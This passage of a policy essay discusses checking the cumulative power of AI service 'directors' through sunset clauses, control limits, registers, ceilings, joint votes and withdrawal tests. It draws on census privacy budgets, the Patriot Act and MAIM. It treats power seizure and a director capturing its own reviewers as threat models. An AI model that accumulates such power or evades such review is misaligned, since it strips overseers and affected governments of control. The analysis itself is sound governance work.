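| 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

These are worst cases, and the real loss may be much smaller. An office can set a total budget in advance and stop publishing when it runs out, without having to decide whether the twentieth release is dangerous in itself.

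Even with a perfect unit, someone still has to decide how large the budget should be. The US Census Bureau planned a total privacy-loss budget of 12.2 for its 2020 redistricting data, then raised it to 19.61 after users complained that the figures weren't accurate enough. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues reported that Apple's Mac software allowed privacy losses of up to 16 a day and renewed the budget every day, though Apple disputed their analysis. A yearly limit on new AI services would similarly let the total keep growing if nobody counted the services from earlier years.

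A parliament could give a director a power budget in the four-service example, but only because the example has known probabilities, independent services and a fixed rival. Each service multiplied the chance of stopping a rival by 1.8, so capping that chance at 40% would allow any three services but not all four. The privacy limit holds whatever the outsider already knows and however cleverly he analyses the data, whereas a limit on power would have to change whenever an ally closed its cyber-defence unit or a rival learned to hide its computers.

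When the rules are simple enough, political scientists can measure power exactly. In 1958 the ministers of the European Economic Community had 17 votes between them and needed 12 to pass certain decisions. Luxembourg had one vote, and every other country had two or four. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because their votes always added up to an even number. It therefore had 6% of the votes but no voting power. A director's power also depends on hacking, soldiers' loyalty and how rivals respond, and nobody has a formula for those.

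### Approvals that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a fixed date unless reviewers renew it. Repealing an open-ended power can take two thirds of both houses if the president objects, as Congress found with the 2001 war authorization. When a power has an end date, a majority in either house can stop it by refusing to renew it.

Legislators usually renew laws and agencies that are due to expire. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks with end dates on 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Section 702, a surveillance law passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages, including those to Americans, without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Texas has put its state agencies through regular sunset reviews since 1977. In several hundred reviews, it has abolished roughly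 40 agencies and moved the work of roughly 50 more elsewhere.

Renewal can still be an opportunity to change a law. Members of Congress used a deadline in 2015 to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the two remaining Patriot Act provisions lapsed in 2020. In 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The House would have been under much less pressure to hold that vote if Section 702 had no end date.

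It also matters who can renew an expiring power. American national emergencies expire after a year, but the president can extend them by issuing a notice. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has continued ever since. For AI services, the director shouldn't be able to renew its own powers. A refusal shouldn't be final either, or expiry dates will do little good, as in the earlier example of a regulator and an agency.

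### Limits on common control

Another approach is to allow the services but limit how many one party can command. American banking law does this with deposits. Since 1994, it has generally barred a bank from buying another if the buyer would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. The rule doesn't stop a bank from growing past 10% by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase did. It also has an exception for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan to buy First Republic in 2023.

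Both gaps could matter for AI. A director could gain power through upgrades without acquiring a new service, and an emergency could justify giving the most capable director even more to do.

A limit on control could still be very effective for complementary services, because a director that commands only two of the four services in the earlier example is much weaker than one that commands all four. The limit would have to cover shared suppliers as well as directors.

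### A cumulative review for AI services

Existing AI laws don't require anyone to add up and review everything one director commands. The EU's AI Act mostly sorts systems by how risky their use is. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that such rules focus on particular uses and leave the concentration of power comparatively underexamined. The Act also places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which is a partial answer.

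A workable review could have four parts.

1. **A register.** It would list each service's director, supplier, data and abilities, as well as any other service it can connect to. It would include upgrades, companies' internal systems and secret military services, though only cleared reviewers would see some entries. It would also record who had given up their own defences because they relied on a service.
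2. **A stated ceiling.** Reviewers would decide in advance what no director may be able to do, such as shut down data centres in another member country without that country's agreement. Crossing the ceiling would act as a tripwire for a wider review.
3. **A vote on the combined system.** All the bodies that approved the parts would vote, and so would any government whose computers the system could reach. They would vote when a new service, upgrade or reorganization took the director over the ceiling, and also every few years. If the vote failed, the latest change wouldn't take effect.
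4. **A tested way to withdraw.** Each year, the people who rely on a service would switch it off for a day and work without it. If they couldn't, reviewers would treat the approval as permanent, whatever its legal end date.

In the opening example, the reshuffle would have triggered a vote even though the agency installed nothing new. The allied governments could then have kept all three services and refused to put them under one command.

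A joint vote would also help the three bodies that each approved a service and ended up worse off, because they could refuse all three services together. The vote should let them remove parts of the system, to avoid the problems of a single package vote.

The reviewers could hold exercises to find out whether a director has reached the ceiling. A team with the director's powers would try to stop a mock AI project that another team was hiding and defending. Five successes in 20 attempts would suggest a 25% chance of stopping a real one, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Real opponents would also behave differently from volunteers. The estimate would be rough but more informative than a count of contracts.

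Banking offers a partial precedent for planned withdrawal. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks have had to write plans for how they could fail without a government rescue. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the biggest banks as not credible. A written plan is weaker evidence than a one-day trial without the service, but the regulators at least checked whether the plans would work.

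### What if there is no time?

A review could delay a service that would have prevented a disaster. Suppose the review takes three months, the yearly chance of a disaster is 4%, and the service would prevent half of all such disasters. The chance of a disaster during the delay is about 1%, so waiting adds about half a percentage point of risk. The review is worth having if it lowers the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by more than half a point. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 40%, waiting would add about six points, and the review would be much harder to justify.

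So the review needs an emergency route. A small group of reviewers could approve a service for, say, 60 days. The full vote would follow, and the director could not renew the temporary approval. The group could also examine likely emergency services in advance to save time.

Emergency approval routes tend to expand. After President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, the Interior Department offered to finish full environmental statements for energy projects in 28 days, compared with a usual limit that Kranz and Perls give as two years. In the model of a court and a president, the court also gave up the most during emergencies. An automatic end date therefore matters more for an emergency approval than for an ordinary one, and engineers should build it into the service if they can.

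### Arguments about the threshold

Since power has no agreed unit, any ceiling will be partly arbitrary, and directors will aim to stay just below it. Wollmann's merger study is a warning about this. But people can keep a ceiling while disagreeing about where to set it, as they do with speed limits. Crossing the ceiling would lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, so setting it somewhat too low would mostly waste reviewers' time.

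The Irish case also suggests how to make a review harder to avoid. The CJEU objected to thresholds that considered only size, because even a small project can do great damage if it is in a sensitive place. Similarly, a small service should trigger a review if it supplies the one ability a director lacks.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

A director might come to control the people who judge the total, as Turkey's government did with its judges. This could be worse than no review, because the director could point to an official finding that the combined system was acceptable.

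The Irish case succeeded because the Commission didn't answer to the Irish government. An AI review would need several bodies that could start it, such as a foreign government, a court or a minority in parliament. None of them should depend on the director for money or appointments. The reviewers should also decide for themselves which services belong together. According to WilmerHale, some judges after *Seven County* even inferred where an agency had drawn the line between projects and then deferred to it. A director given the same deference could define most of the combined system as somebody else's project.

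None of this would stop a director who already had decisive power and was willing to ignore the rules, so the review has to happen while other people can still enforce the result.

### Is anything piecemeal good enough?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that AI's challenges are "far too broad, and far too serious, for piecemeal measures". They propose a comprehensive strategy in which states would threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would also keep AI chips away from terrorists and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

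They have a point that some measures work only together. A ban on smuggling chips, for example, isn't much use if nobody knows where the chips are. A government that considered the whole strategy at once would also be more likely to notice what the parts add up to, so in that respect their argument supports a cumulative review.

Their remark is a single sentence about AI policy in general, though, and the strategy itself involves small steps. It includes chips that report their location, surveillance of rival projects, prepared cyberattacks on data centres and AI in military command. Different agencies would have to build and approve these over many years. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say most of the problems need "ongoing adaptation" because each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

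Outside rivals might deter a director, since they would sabotage any project that could let the director dominate them. But they would have to recognize the danger in time, and a series of approved defences may never look like a bid for dominance. Good enough network defences would also make sabotage harder.

A legislature that approved the whole strategy in 2025 would have known what the parts were for, but not what the AI models of 2030 would be able to do with them.
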